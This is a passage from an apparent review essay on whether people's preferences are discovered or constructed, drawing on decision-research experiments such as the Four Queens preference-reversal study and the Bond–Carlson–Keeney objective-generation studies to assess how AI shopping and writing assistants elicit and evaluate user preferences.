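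Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they "model discovery rather than construction", and that the agent can therefore only bring out possibilities towards which the user is already disposed. They add that their users may appear to construct intents, because a user can state only what the agent has brought up. Someone who read a single conversation couldn't tell discovery from construction.

Saracay and colleagues use the word "construct", including in their title, and cite Fischhoff and other researchers who hold the construction view. Their usage is defensible, because before the explanation the novice has no opinion about lugs that she could report or use to choose a boot, so in some sense the conversation produces one. But the target had already determined what that opinion would be, so the conversation determined only whether she would form it. The simulator's instructions also fit discovery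 better, since they describe new preferences as ones that the shopper has "just realized" matter to her.

The fixed target causes a further problem if the construction view is right about real customers. Suppose a woman bought a viscose dress because it was at the top of the shop's page. CoPref would treat viscose as what she wanted all along. If an agent later helped her simulated counterpart choose a cotton dress that suited her just as well, CoShop would count it as a failure, judging one constructed choice by the result of another. DiscoverLLM has the same problem with stories. The research on writing that Kim and colleagues cite suggests that writers work out what they want as they write, so a different draft might have led the same writer to a different and equally good story.

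Neither model covers trade-offs in much detail, either. Preference states and trees record what the user wants, but not how much of one thing she would give up for another. In CoPref she doesn't strictly need to know this, because the catalogue contains an item with everything she wants. The novice had difficulty choosing between grip and weight, and facts about lugs couldn't settle the matter. Once the designers choose a boot for her, she no longer has to make that choice.

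### A user without a target

A model of construction would have to let the conversation affect the content of a preference. CoPref sets the preferred value of a feature to φ(x*, f), which doesn't mention the conversation. The alternative is something like

preferred value = h(B, a₁, …, aₜ, ε),

where B stands for the values and firm preferences that the user brings with her, a₁ to aₜ are the agent's actions in order, and ε is chance. The function h has to allow different sequences to produce different results. It should also let preferences weaken or reverse, since the job-offer experiment by Simon and colleagues found that most such shifts faded within a week.

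The novice's trade-off between slipping and weight shows how this could work. She was sure only that one bad slip was worth between 500 g and 20,000 g of extra weight to her, and deep lugs were the better choice if the figure was above 2,000 g. Suppose she settles on a figure by recalling considerations, and the more of them favour grip, the higher it is. One simple rule of this kind is

figure = 500 × 40^q,

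where q is the share of the considerations she recalls that favour grip. If none do, the figure is 500 g, and if all do, it is 20,000 g.

The numbers from the earlier illustration of query theory then give two different answers.

- If the agent asks about weight first, she recalls six considerations for lightness and two for grip. Then q = 2/8, the figure is about 1,260 g, and she wants shallow lugs.
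- If it asks about grip first, she recalls four for grip and three for lightness. Then q = 4/7, the figure is about 4,120 g, and she wants deep lugs.

Both figures are consistent with everything she was sure of at the start. The rule is invented, and people may settle such questions differently. But under this rule the same user, given the same facts, can end up with either preference, which can't happen in CoPref or DiscoverLLM.

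An agent that talks to such a user is much harder to score. CoShop counts an agent as successful if the user picks the target, and this user has no target. Measuring her satisfaction wouldn't help, because she would be content with her boots after either conversation. Researchers could check whether the agent had led her outside the range she started with. This would rule out an agent that persuaded her to carry 100 g for a trivial reduction in risk, but it would allow any figure between 500 g and 20,000 g. They could also simulate many conversations and reward the agent if she usually reached the same choice, but an agent that always asked about grip first would score very well.

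The researchers could compromise by fixing some preferences and leaving others open. They could then grade the agent on whether it found a wide boot in the right size and within budget. For lug depth, they could check only that it gave the user accurate facts about both grip and weight.

They would still have to decide how strongly the order of questions affects her. If recalling one set of considerations didn't interfere with recalling the other, she would recall all six for lightness and all four for grip. Then in both conversations q would be 4/10, the figure would be about 2,190 g, and she would want deep lugs. Asking about weight first would then be harmless, whereas with the stronger interference it changes what she buys. Simulations can't show which assumption is closer to the truth, so researchers would have to measure the effect in people.

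## Whether people can say what matters to them when asked

Researchers can start with the simpler task of measuring how much people can say unaided about what they want, before measuring how far an agent's questions sway them. If people already hold their preferences and only need to be asked, they should be able to list most of what matters to them, especially for a decision they have just made.

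### Business students and their missing objectives

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested this on MBA students, who had all recently chosen a business school. The students imagined choosing again and wrote down every objective relevant to them. They then read a master list of 28 objectives, such as "availability of electives" and "geographic location", and ticked the relevant ones. They also marked which ticked objectives matched something they had written, so the researchers didn't have to interpret the students' wording.

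The 62 students who completed the task correctly came up with an average of 6.0 relevant objectives themselves, and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw the list. Of these students, 71% had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first.

These students ranked their objectives right after the matching step, so they knew which ones they had thought of themselves and might have favoured those. In a second study, the researchers had 70 executive MBA students wait about a week before ranking, so they were less likely to remember which objectives were their own. Even more of these students had missed important objectives.

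A third study followed 28 first-year students who were still choosing a summer internship. Although they had a week to think about their objectives, received a reminder partway through, and could consult other people, they missed more than half of those objectives.

| | Business school, full-time students | Business school, executive students | Summer internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
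| Relevant objectives they came up with | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Relevant objectives they only recognised | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Missed their most important objective | 10% | 35% | not ranked |
| Missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | not ranked |

The internship students rated the objectives from 1 to 9 instead of ranking them. On average, they gave 7.4 to the objectives they had thought of and 6.8 to the ones they had only recognised.

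Ralph Keeney had found something similar in the 1990s, when he interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software, which the disc-drive maker Seagate had put together from about a dozen smaller firms. He spent about an hour asking each of them about the company's objectives, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and so on, and then sent them their lists to correct and extend. The combined lists contained 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half.

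Bond and colleagues say that the executives later recognised the other objectives as relevant. Their evidence is that the group agreed when Keeney presented the combined list, but the executives did not go through it item by item. The executives were also describing what a company should aim for, which one person may not know in full. The case is therefore weaker evidence about personal preferences than the student studies.

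### Carelessness and suggestion

The students may have written down only a few objectives to finish quickly. Bond and colleagues reasoned that, if so, those with the shortest lists should have recognised the most new objectives afterwards. But in the first study, the correlation between list length and the number of new objectives recognised was slightly positive (r = 0.18) and could easily have been chance. This test is weak because students who care about many things will probably both write and tick more objectives, which could hide the effect of rushing.

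The master list may also have given students objectives they did not already have. To see whether students would approve of anything they were shown, the researchers added two objectives to the internship ratings. A chance to mentor other employees, which was not on the master list and which no student had mentioned, received an average rating of 2.9 out of 9. Improving communication skills, which was on the list but which only five students had ticked, averaged 4.7. The recognised objectives averaged 6.8.

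The students were clearly selective, but that doesn't show they already held the objectives they recognised. A student who had never considered whether an internship "provides a structured program for learning and training" could have formed the preference during the study by reading the phrase and deciding that it sounded important, then ticked it and rated it highly five days later.

Past behaviour could help show whether people already held a preference that they left off their list. The students in the first two studies had already chosen a school, so the researchers could have checked whether those who recognised "geographic location" as important but hadn't listed it had applied mainly to schools in one area. If so, they must have held the preference and acted on it, but failed to write it down. An incomplete list also doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision, since a student can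 leave out location and still reject a school for being too far away. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence on whether incomplete lists make decisions worse.

Forgetting is still the most plausible explanation for many of the omissions. A business student very likely wanted to be well paid before reading the words "compensates me well". The results are evidence that people can't recall everything they want when asked, but not that they lacked those wants beforehand. The results also don't cover trade-offs between objectives. A student who ticks both pay and location hasn't said how much pay she would give up to live near her family.

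### Which prompts bring back more

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, studied what causes these omissions and how to reduce them. They had 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them a longer list, and asked why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave a usable explanation, about half said they had focused too narrowly, and 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough.

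The researchers also looked for narrow thinking in their earlier data. They divided each master list into four categories and, for each student, ranked the categories by how many objectives the student had come up with. In the first study, students had produced an average of 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest. But some categories would come out fuller than others even if students thought of objectives at random. If a student had 16 relevant objectives, four in each category, and thought of seven at random, the fullest category would contain 2.8 on average and the emptiest 0.7. This gap is about as wide as the one in the data, so the reanalysis is poor evidence of narrow thinking.

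The experiments on prompts are more informative. In one, 158 MBA students listed their objectives for choosing a school. Some started from a blank page, some had headings such as "personal costs", and some saw four examples. Students given headings wrote more than those with a blank page, but both groups later recognised 7.9 objectives on the master list that they had left out. Students who had seen examples recognised 10.8, so the examples seem to have made their lists less complete.

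Psychologists call this part-list cueing, in which seeing some items from a set makes the others harder to recall. Query theory relies on similar interference. The examples may have made the effect worse, since three of the four concerned reputation or rankings. If an agent asks the novice what matters in a boot, "such as grip or ankle support", she might be less likely to mention her trouble with narrow toes.

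In the largest experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship. The researchers then asked each student for more in one of six ways. Five of the requests began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first and can think of more with a little effort.

| Request | Average number added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
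| Review your list and add anything you missed (no warning) | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any others | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any others under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Four out of five students added nothing in response to the simple request, which resembles an agent asking "Anything else?" The warning increased the average number of added objectives fivefold. Students rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones (averages of 7.23 and 7.28 out of 9). However, some may have invented objectives to reach the target, and they could have rated those highly too.

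These results also weaken the earlier argument that carelessness doesn't explain the omissions. A few sentences of encouragement added nearly three objectives to a list of six, so the students had probably stopped before they ran out. Some of the objectives they seemed to have forgotten may be ones they didn't bother to mention.

### Twenty-five sweater shoppers

The business students faced few technical terms, since most people know what pay and location are, whereas the novice had never heard of lugs. Saracay and colleagues support CoPref with a small survey about features that people may not understand or be able to picture.

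Each of the 25 participants imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. An online form asked about ten features, including price, material, neckline, shoulder style and whether the sweater should have a belt or tie. For each feature, participants could

- answer in their own words,
- say that they weren't sure and ask for examples,
- say that they weren't sure and ask for an explanation, or
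- say that they didn't care.

Every participant asked for help at least once. Eleven wanted examples for some features and explanations for others, while 14 wanted only one kind of help. After seeing the help they had requested, participants stated a preference in 85% of cases with examples and 75% of cases with explanations. Gender was the only feature that drew the same type of response from everyone, which supports CoPref's assumption that the help a feature requires depends on the user.

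The researchers recruited a small sample by word of mouth. Most participants were probably under 30, and most used AI tools often. Even with a random sample of 25, as many as 11% of shoppers could need no help and the study might still find none of them. Participants who asked for help might also have been able to answer without it, since looking at pictures of necklines takes little effort and may be more interesting than typing. A second group that wasn't offered help would have shown how many people could answer on their own.

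How the researchers counted answers is a bigger problem. They treated "I don't care" as a settled preference when participants gave it at the start. Some of these participants may have found sweaters with and without belts equally good, but others may never have thought about belts or may have just wanted to finish the form. After participants saw examples or an explanation, "I don't care" no longer counted as a success, but anything they typed in the text box did. A participant who looked at ten necklines and typed "a normal one" would have counted as having formed a preference.

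It is also unclear how much the examples and explanations helped, because nobody saw the same question again without them. Some participants might have answered on a second attempt anyway, as the business students did when the researchers pushed them to keep thinking. The survey can't show whether the help led to better choices, because Saracay and colleagues didn't repeat the questions later to see whether the answers lasted, and nobody chose a real sweater. It does show that people will ask for help even with ordinary clothes and usually have something to say afterwards.

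### "I don't know" and "exactly the same"

Economists have tried to distinguish people who say "I don't care" because they are indifferent between the options from those who say it because they are undecided, meaning they have no view.

A small change in price can help distinguish indifference from indecision. The novice knew only that the deep-treaded boots were worth between $120 and $180 to her, so suppose she can't say whether she would buy them at $150. If she were indifferent between the boots and the money, she would buy them at a one-dollar discount. If she is undecided, she will probably be no surer at $149, or even at $130. Philosophers call this a small-improvement argument. It relies on assumptions about how consistent she is, and *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out exactly which conditions of rationality the argument needs to show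 that preferences are incomplete.

A more direct method is to let people say when they can't rank two options. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, had 639 Americans compare pairs of gambles online. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. For each pair, participants could rank one gamble above the other, rank them "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. The researchers told participants that an algorithm would learn from their answers and might later pick a gamble for them, but would ignore every pair they said they couldn't rank. This gave participants a reason to give a ranking only when they had one.

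Although 39% of people said "I don't know" at least once, they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. Most people could rank almost all of these gambles, which gives some support to the standard assumption that preferences are complete, at least for small sums of money.

Participants mostly seem to have distinguished "exactly the same" from "I don't know". When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% said "exactly the same" and fewer than 1% said "I don't know". They tended to say "exactly the same" about similar gambles and "I don't know" when the gambles differed more, so that they had to weigh a larger gain in one case against a larger loss in the other. In a further test, 200 new participants compared gambles with some of the amounts hidden. When asked to compare "$14 or x" with "$14 or y" without knowing x or y, 36% said "I don't know" but 51% said "exactly the same", so people may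 sometimes give the second answer when they are undecided too.

Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the indecision came from unclear tastes rather than uncertainty about the probability of winning. Participants couldn't be sure how likely the word was to be a verb, and that alone might have kept some of them from ranking the gambles. But 36% of those who felt certain of the probability said "I don't know" at least once, not much less than the 43% of those who felt uncertain. When the researchers told new participants the exact probability, 37% still said it at least once.

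The economist Robert Aumann proposed a model of unclear tastes in 1962. Instead of one utility function, a person has a set U of them, and she ranks x at least as high as y only if they all agree:

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

For gambles, u(x) stands for expected utility. The novice's uncertainty about lugs fits this model well. U contains one function for each figure in her range of 500 g to 20,000 g for a bad slip. The functions differ on deep lugs because the threshold of 2,000 g lies inside that range. Facts about lugs can move the threshold, but they don't remove functions from U.

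Nielsen and Rigotti suspect that many people have gaps in their preferences that they don't notice. When the same participants had to choose between the gambles without the extra answers, 95% contradicted at least one ranking they gave in the other part of the experiment. Some of these contradictions could reflect hidden indecision, but many may have been slips, since participants had to make 50 comparisons twice.

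### Paying to put off a choice

People may say "I don't know" too readily, since they lose little by saying it. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) therefore attached a small penalty to indecision. Students at St Andrews in Scotland chose from 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of £10 gift cards for local shops, cafés and restaurants. They could tick as many pairs as they liked, and half of the students could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

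At the end, one randomly selected menu determined each student's reward. A student who had ticked every pair on it received one of them at random, plus £2.40 in cash. A student who had put off the choice had to make it then and received only £2.10 in cash. A student who found all the pairs equally good had no reason to give up 30p, since she could simply tick them all. But an undecided student might think more time was worth 30p, even though she would receive no new information.

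About half of the students who could put off a choice did so at least once, and they did it on about 12% of the menus with two pairs. They don't seem to have skipped questions to finish early, because they took longer to put off a choice when the menu was longer, and they had to stay in the laboratory for at least 50 minutes.

Gerasimou looked at what each student did across all the menus to separate indifference from indecision. Suppose a student chooses only when one option is at least as good as every other, and otherwise waits. If she is indifferent between bookshop and café cards, she will tick both or neither whenever both are available. If she can't compare them, she will never tick either while the other is available. In a summary published with the data under the same title, Gerasimou (2026) reports that a complete ranking best explained the choices of 33% of the students, and one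 of two models with incomplete rankings best explained those of another 22%. None of the models fitted the remaining 45% well.

Students who could put off a choice were also more consistent when they did choose. About 13% of them made choices that fitted a complete ranking perfectly, compared with 4% of the students who always had to choose. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reported a similar difference in an earlier experiment, where people could pick only one option from each menu. A likely reason is that people who have to choose give an answer even when they have no preference, and such answers are more likely to conflict.

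The separation is imperfect, because an undecided student could also tick everything and leave the outcome to chance. Students without the option to wait ticked everything slightly more often (8.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% for those who could wait), which suggests that a few of them were doing this. Willingness to leave a choice to chance therefore can't prove indifference. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) designed a task in which complete and incomplete preferences lead to different patterns of choice. About half of the participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. Cettolin and Riedl could not explain this by mistakes or by people treating options as equal because the differences were too small to notice.

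### Four kinds of silence, and which of them the studies found

The experiments with gambles and gift cards are the best evidence that people sometimes have no preference to report. Participants could see the options, so they didn't need to recall a list of objectives, and in the version with known probabilities they also had all the relevant facts. The novice who still can't say how much extra weight better grip is worth after a full explanation of lugs is in much the same position.

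The business students left out objectives for a different reason. They immediately recognised most of the missing objectives as things they already wanted, and they named more of them when encouraged. They seem to have forgotten some and not bothered to mention others. Both explanations are compatible with the retrieval view, provided its supporters stop assuming that one open question is enough to elicit everything a person wants.

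The sweater survey is harder to classify. Requests for examples suggest that some people know what they like only when they see it, and requests for explanations suggest that others lack a fact or have not formed a preference. But the survey accepted any answer, so its results don't show whether a participant recognised her favourite neckline or chose one at random.

A supporter of the discovery view could still reply that the undecided participants needed more practice than an hour with gift-card menus.

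## Whether preferences survive a change of question and the passage of time

Most people in the experiments with gambles and gift cards ranked most of the options. If they held those rankings beforehand, they should give the same answers when someone asks in a different way or asks again a week later. Psychologists have tested both predictions, starting with gambles in the late 1960s, and ran one of their early experiments in a casino.

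### Two bets at the Four Queens

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, describe a game that they ran for ten weeks on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Forty-four people completed it, including seven casino dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher, and they gambled with their own money. They began by choosing between bets in pairs, such as this one:

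- The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24.
- The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5.

On average, the two bets pay the same:

safer bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips

long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 13.2 − 4.2 = 9 chips

Later, each player received the same bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which she would sell each back to the dealer. The dealer then made a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, she played it. This rule gave players a reason to name their true prices. Someone who values a bet at 9 chips but asks for 12 will miss an offer of 11. If she asks for 6, she may have to sell for 7.

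A player with a single ranking would put the higher price on the bet she had chosen. Slovic reports that players chose the two bets above about equally often, but that 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. Across all ten pairs of favourable bets, Lichtenstein and Slovic counted 229 choices of the safer bet, and in 185 of them (81%) the player priced the long shot higher. Players who chose the long shot priced the safer bet higher only 10% of the time.

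The same figures also show that the choices had little to do with the prices. Players priced the long shot higher in 90% of the cases where they had chosen it and in 81% of the cases where they had rejected it.

Random mistakes are an unlikely explanation. If each player had one true ranking and her prices always followed it, her choices would have gone against it 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

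The researchers made reversals easy to find. Both bets in a pair had the same expected value, so players had little reason to favour either. There would presumably have been far fewer reversals if one bet had been worth 9 chips and the other 2. The stakes were also low. Slovic gives the value of a chip as 25 cents, but players chose that value in only three of the 53 completed games. In 32 games they chose 5 cents, which made a 9-chip bet worth 45 cents.

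### Economists try to remove the effect

In 1979, Charles Plott, who later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, and his fellow economist David Grether ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have led participants to behave oddly. The reversals persisted even when Grether and Plott added special incentives, controlled for the order of the tasks, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions.

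Other economists raised the payoffs or put the money participants could lose on a desk in front of them. Reversals were somewhat less common when the money was on the desk, but many remained. *Preference Reversals* (2010) notes that incentives had little effect on the overall rate of reversals in either the casino study or Grether and Plott's, though researchers still argue about how much incentives matter.

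### Intransitive preferences or two sets of answers

A reversal could mean that a person's preferences go round in a circle, or that her prices and choices don't measure the same thing. Let H be the safer bet, which has the higher probability of winning, and L the long shot. Let C(H) and C(L) be the prices she puts on them. A reversal is the combination

H ≻ L and C(L) > C(H).

If her price for each bet is exactly as good to her as the bet itself, then

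C(H) ~ H ≻ L ~ C(L) > C(H),

and she prefers a sum of money to itself. Either her preferences violate transitivity, or a price she states isn't worth the same to her as the bet, which violates procedure invariance.

In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to tell these apart by adding a sum of money between the two prices. Suppose a player chooses the safer bet but prices it at 8 chips and the long shot at 14. The experimenter has her choose between each bet and 11 chips.

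| Long shot or 11 chips? | Safer bet or 11 chips? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 11 chips | Her preferences are intransitive |
| 11 chips | 11 chips | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safer bet | She underpriced the safer bet |
| 11 chips | Safer bet | She did both |

Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, and in nearly two-thirds of all cases the person had overpriced the long shot, for example by saying it was worth 14 chips and then taking 11 chips instead. This overpricing also counts against the idea that the casino players' prices were right and their choices were mistakes. But "overpriced" only means that the price was too high to match the person's choices, and those choices may not be their true preferences either.

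Loomes and Pogrebna (2016) also conclude that intransitive choice isn't the main cause. They found that people's answers were highly regular within choice tasks and within valuation tasks. This is a problem for an agent that looks for contradictions to test whether a user has a settled view. If it asks only for choices, or only for prices, it could get consistent answers from someone who would rank the options differently under the other method.

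The overpricing seems to arise because people give extra weight to the size of the prize when it is in the same unit as the price. In one experiment that Slovic describes, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass instead of money. Reversals also occur without gambling. When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash value on the later one.

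The units may also matter outside the laboratory. In another experiment, people compared cleaner air with a better computer. In 41% of cases, they chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. People are used to seeing prices on computers, and clean air offers a nobler reason for a choice. An agent that asks a shopper what she would pay for each of two things can't assume that she would choose the one she priced higher.

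### Highway deaths and the cost of preventing them

Asking people to choose can also distort how much weight they give a feature. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two highway safety programmes. Programme X, at $55 million, saved more lives than programme Y but cost more per life saved, and 67% of people chose it.

Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four figures missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers imply a choice: someone who writes that X would be as good as Y if X cost $40 million should prefer Y when X costs $55 million. On this basis, only 4% favoured X.

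This is the prominence effect, in which the most important feature counts for more when people choose between options than when they match them. Because different people answered each version, the experiment can't show how many individuals would have contradicted themselves. But chance differences between the groups couldn't plausibly account for a gap of 63 percentage points. Slovic reports that the researchers found the same effect in every problem of this kind they tried.

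Neither figure is an obvious measure of how much people value a life. Someone choosing between X and Y can decide that lives matter more than money and stop there, but someone filling in a cost has to work with the numbers, which may lead her to treat the problem as arithmetic and give the deaths too little weight. A government trying to follow public opinion would fund X after one survey and Y after the other.

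### Markets with repetition and penalties

Slovic credits the economists Chu and Chu in 1990, and Cox and Grether a few years later, with eliminating preference reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

One kind of penalty is a "money pump". Suppose the player who priced the safer bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 14 will trade at those prices. The experimenter sells her the long shot for 14 chips, lets her swap it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and buys that back for 8. She has lost 6 chips and has no bet to play. The experimenter can repeat this until the player changes a price or a choice.

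Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people bid in repeated auctions. After five rounds, people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and reversals in the predicted direction were no longer more common than reversals in the opposite direction. When people named prices individually, by the same method as the casino players, the results were similar to the auction's in the first round but different by the fifth. Repetition alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the change in the auction.

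One explanation, based on Plott's hypothesis, is that the auction gave people the practice they needed to find their underlying preferences. In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden contrast this with the "shaping" hypothesis that people adjust their preferences to the prices they see in the market.

A short calculation shows how shaping could remove a reversal. The player starts with a price of 14 chips for the long shot and keeps her price for the safer bet at 8. After each round, she moves her price for the long shot a third of the way towards the market price. If the market price is 7, her own price after five rounds is

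7 + (14 − 7) × (2/3)⁵ ≈ 7.9.

She now prices the long shot below the safer bet, which matches her original choice, although she has learned only what other people bid. If the market price had been 12, her price would have fallen to about 12.3 and the reversal would have remained.

Later experiments make it hard to believe that markets generally uncover consistent preferences. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found that repeated markets reduced the gap between buying and selling prices but not preference reversals. This counts against the idea that markets reveal consistent preferences at least among marginal traders, whose bids set the price. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, investigated whether bidders in repeated auctions move towards prices they have already seen and concluded that market experience also creates new anomalies.

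The market experiments are better evidence that people can learn to be consistent than that they discover what they wanted all along. A person who loses money whenever her prices and choices conflict can stop the losses by changing either one, and she can't tell from the losses which was wrong. The evidence for discovery would be stronger if comparable people ended up with the same ranking after trading in markets with different prices. A shopper who buys one pair of boots through an agent doesn't get this kind of training.

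### Arbitrary first numbers

Consistent answers can also depend on an arbitrary starting number. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

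Yet nearly all the students priced the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. The three researchers called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness" in their 2003 paper. A person's prices depend on an arbitrary number, but the differences between those prices are sensible.

Suppose one novice first considers whether she would pay $90 for hiking boots and another whether she would pay $220. They might then give these prices:

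| Lug depth | Novice who started with $90 | Novice who started with $220 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | $110 | $170 |
| 5 mm | $120 | $180 |
| 7 mm | $130 | $190 |

Each woman's prices are orderly, and both women value an extra 2 mm at $10. An agent could question either of them at length without finding a contradiction. But if every pair cost $150, one woman would buy boots and the other wouldn't.

Later studies have often found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that the procedure had a very weak effect on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of gambles. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another experiment from the 2003 paper, in which people named the payment they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. They found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. In 2020, Konstantinos Ioannidis,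 Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof tested a large sample with an obviously random number, and it didn't change the price at which people would sell a bottle of wine.

Reviews that pool many studies give the effect more support. In 2019, Sangsuk Yoon, Nathan Fong and Angelika Dimoka combined earlier data with new replications and concluded that first numbers do generally affect what people will pay. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate average effect. The effect is therefore probably real in many settings, but the gap between $16 and $56 is a poor guide to its usual size. An agent's first number may also influence a shopper because she reasonably takes it as information about what good boots cost, whereas her social security number has no bearing on the value of a keyboard.

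### Decoys in realistic choices

Research on how the surrounding options affect people's choices has had a similar history. The best-known example is the decoy effect: adding a boot that is clearly worse than the grippy one makes the grippy one more popular. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto first reported the effect in 1982, and many later experiments found it with options described by a few numbers.

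In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that the decoy effect usually disappeared when people could see or taste the options instead of reading numbers about them. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn tried 91 times to produce it, often with pictures or verbal descriptions of products, and got a reliable effect only 11 times. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only if people notice that it is worse than one of the other options and don't already strongly prefer one of those options.

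These failures support Simonson's complaint that well-known demonstrations came from unusual tasks. Decoys may still distort choices in conversations with agents, because an agent that compares three pairs of boots in a table of weights, lug depths and prices presents them in much the same way as the experiments in which decoys worked.

### What repeated choice does to consistency

Hoeffler and Ariely used unpleasant noises to watch preferences form from the start, because they expected students to have no established tastes in them. Their 84 participants had to weigh a sound's loudness and length against the points they earned for listening to it. During 20 practice trials, one group only read descriptions and another also heard the sounds. A third group made hard choices, in which the louder sound always earned more points. A fourth made easy choices, in which both sounds were equally loud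 and long but one earned fewer points.

Everyone then made 45 choices and rated ten sounds. A choice counted as a violation if the student later rated the rejected sound higher than the chosen one. Among students who had only listened during practice, violations fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine.

Students who practised on easy choices were the most confident in their preferences, and those who practised on hard choices were the least confident. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices made preferences more stable, while easy ones gave students a false sense of security. The evidence about confidence is stronger, because the total number of violations didn't differ reliably between the groups. If an agent starts by showing a novice a good boot and a plainly worse one, she might become confident in her preferences before she has weighed grip against lightness.

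In another experiment, 39 students chose a microwave oven 12 times, each time from three models that differed in price, capacity and power, and then rated all the models. Their choices went against their ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second, so they became more consistent. Random choices would go against the ratings about 67% of the time.

Even the improvement might have come from preferences drifting rather than settling. Both experiments compared choices with ratings made at the end. If a student's preferences drifted throughout the session, her later choices would still match the final ratings better because they were closer in time. The students also became faster and more certain about how much each feature mattered, which could mean that their preferences were settling or that they were getting practice with the task. Asking for ratings again a week later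 would have helped to rule out drift.

### How long a shift lasts

Simon and colleagues retested their students after a week, and most of the shifts produced by choosing between job offers had faded. They then ran a second experiment, with 82 students, to find out how quickly the shifts fade. The students chose between the same two jobs as in the first experiment and then between two others, and rated the features of all four jobs again after an unrelated ten-minute task. The scores below show how far the ratings favoured the job each student chose, on a scale from −5 to 5.

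| | Before seeing the offers | Just after choosing | After the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of jobs, one week | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Original pair of jobs, under 15 minutes | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| New pair of jobs, 10 minutes | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 |

Simon and colleagues emphasise that the shifts had faded in three of the four groups of choosers. But they had not faded among the 63% of students who took the better-paid job, so the average for that pair had barely fallen. The safest conclusion is that these shifts usually disappear within a week and sometimes within minutes.

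The students' choices mostly agreed with the ratings they had given before they saw any offers. Making a decision exaggerated their leanings but didn't reverse them. A supporter of the retrieval or discovery view can therefore argue that the students had stable preferences all along, and that the decision only inflated them for a while. This is a fair reading for familiar things like pay and commuting, but Simon and colleagues expect people to learn something more lasting when they face new features, such as those of a first baby stroller.

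The experiment also made the decision easy to forget, because the jobs were imaginary and the researchers told the students before the last ratings that the companies had moved out of state. Shifts may last longer when a person keeps thinking about what she chose, as a car owner might whenever she buys petrol, or the novice whenever she sees her boots before a hike.

A brief shift in preference can have lasting consequences, because ten minutes is long enough to buy something through an agent. Simon and colleagues suggest that temporary shifts could explain why some purchases seem attractive in the shop but hang unused in the closet. If the novice's enthusiasm for grip fades after she pays, she may be left with a heavy pair that she only slightly preferred or now regrets buying.

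### Four changes of mind in 75 conversations

Kim and colleagues confirmed four reversals in 75 conversations with AI writing assistants. In all four, the user changed their mind rather than giving conflicting answers to two ways of asking. One user, for example, asked for fantasy and later wanted the piece "grounded in reality". Because the sample is small, the true rate of reversals could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

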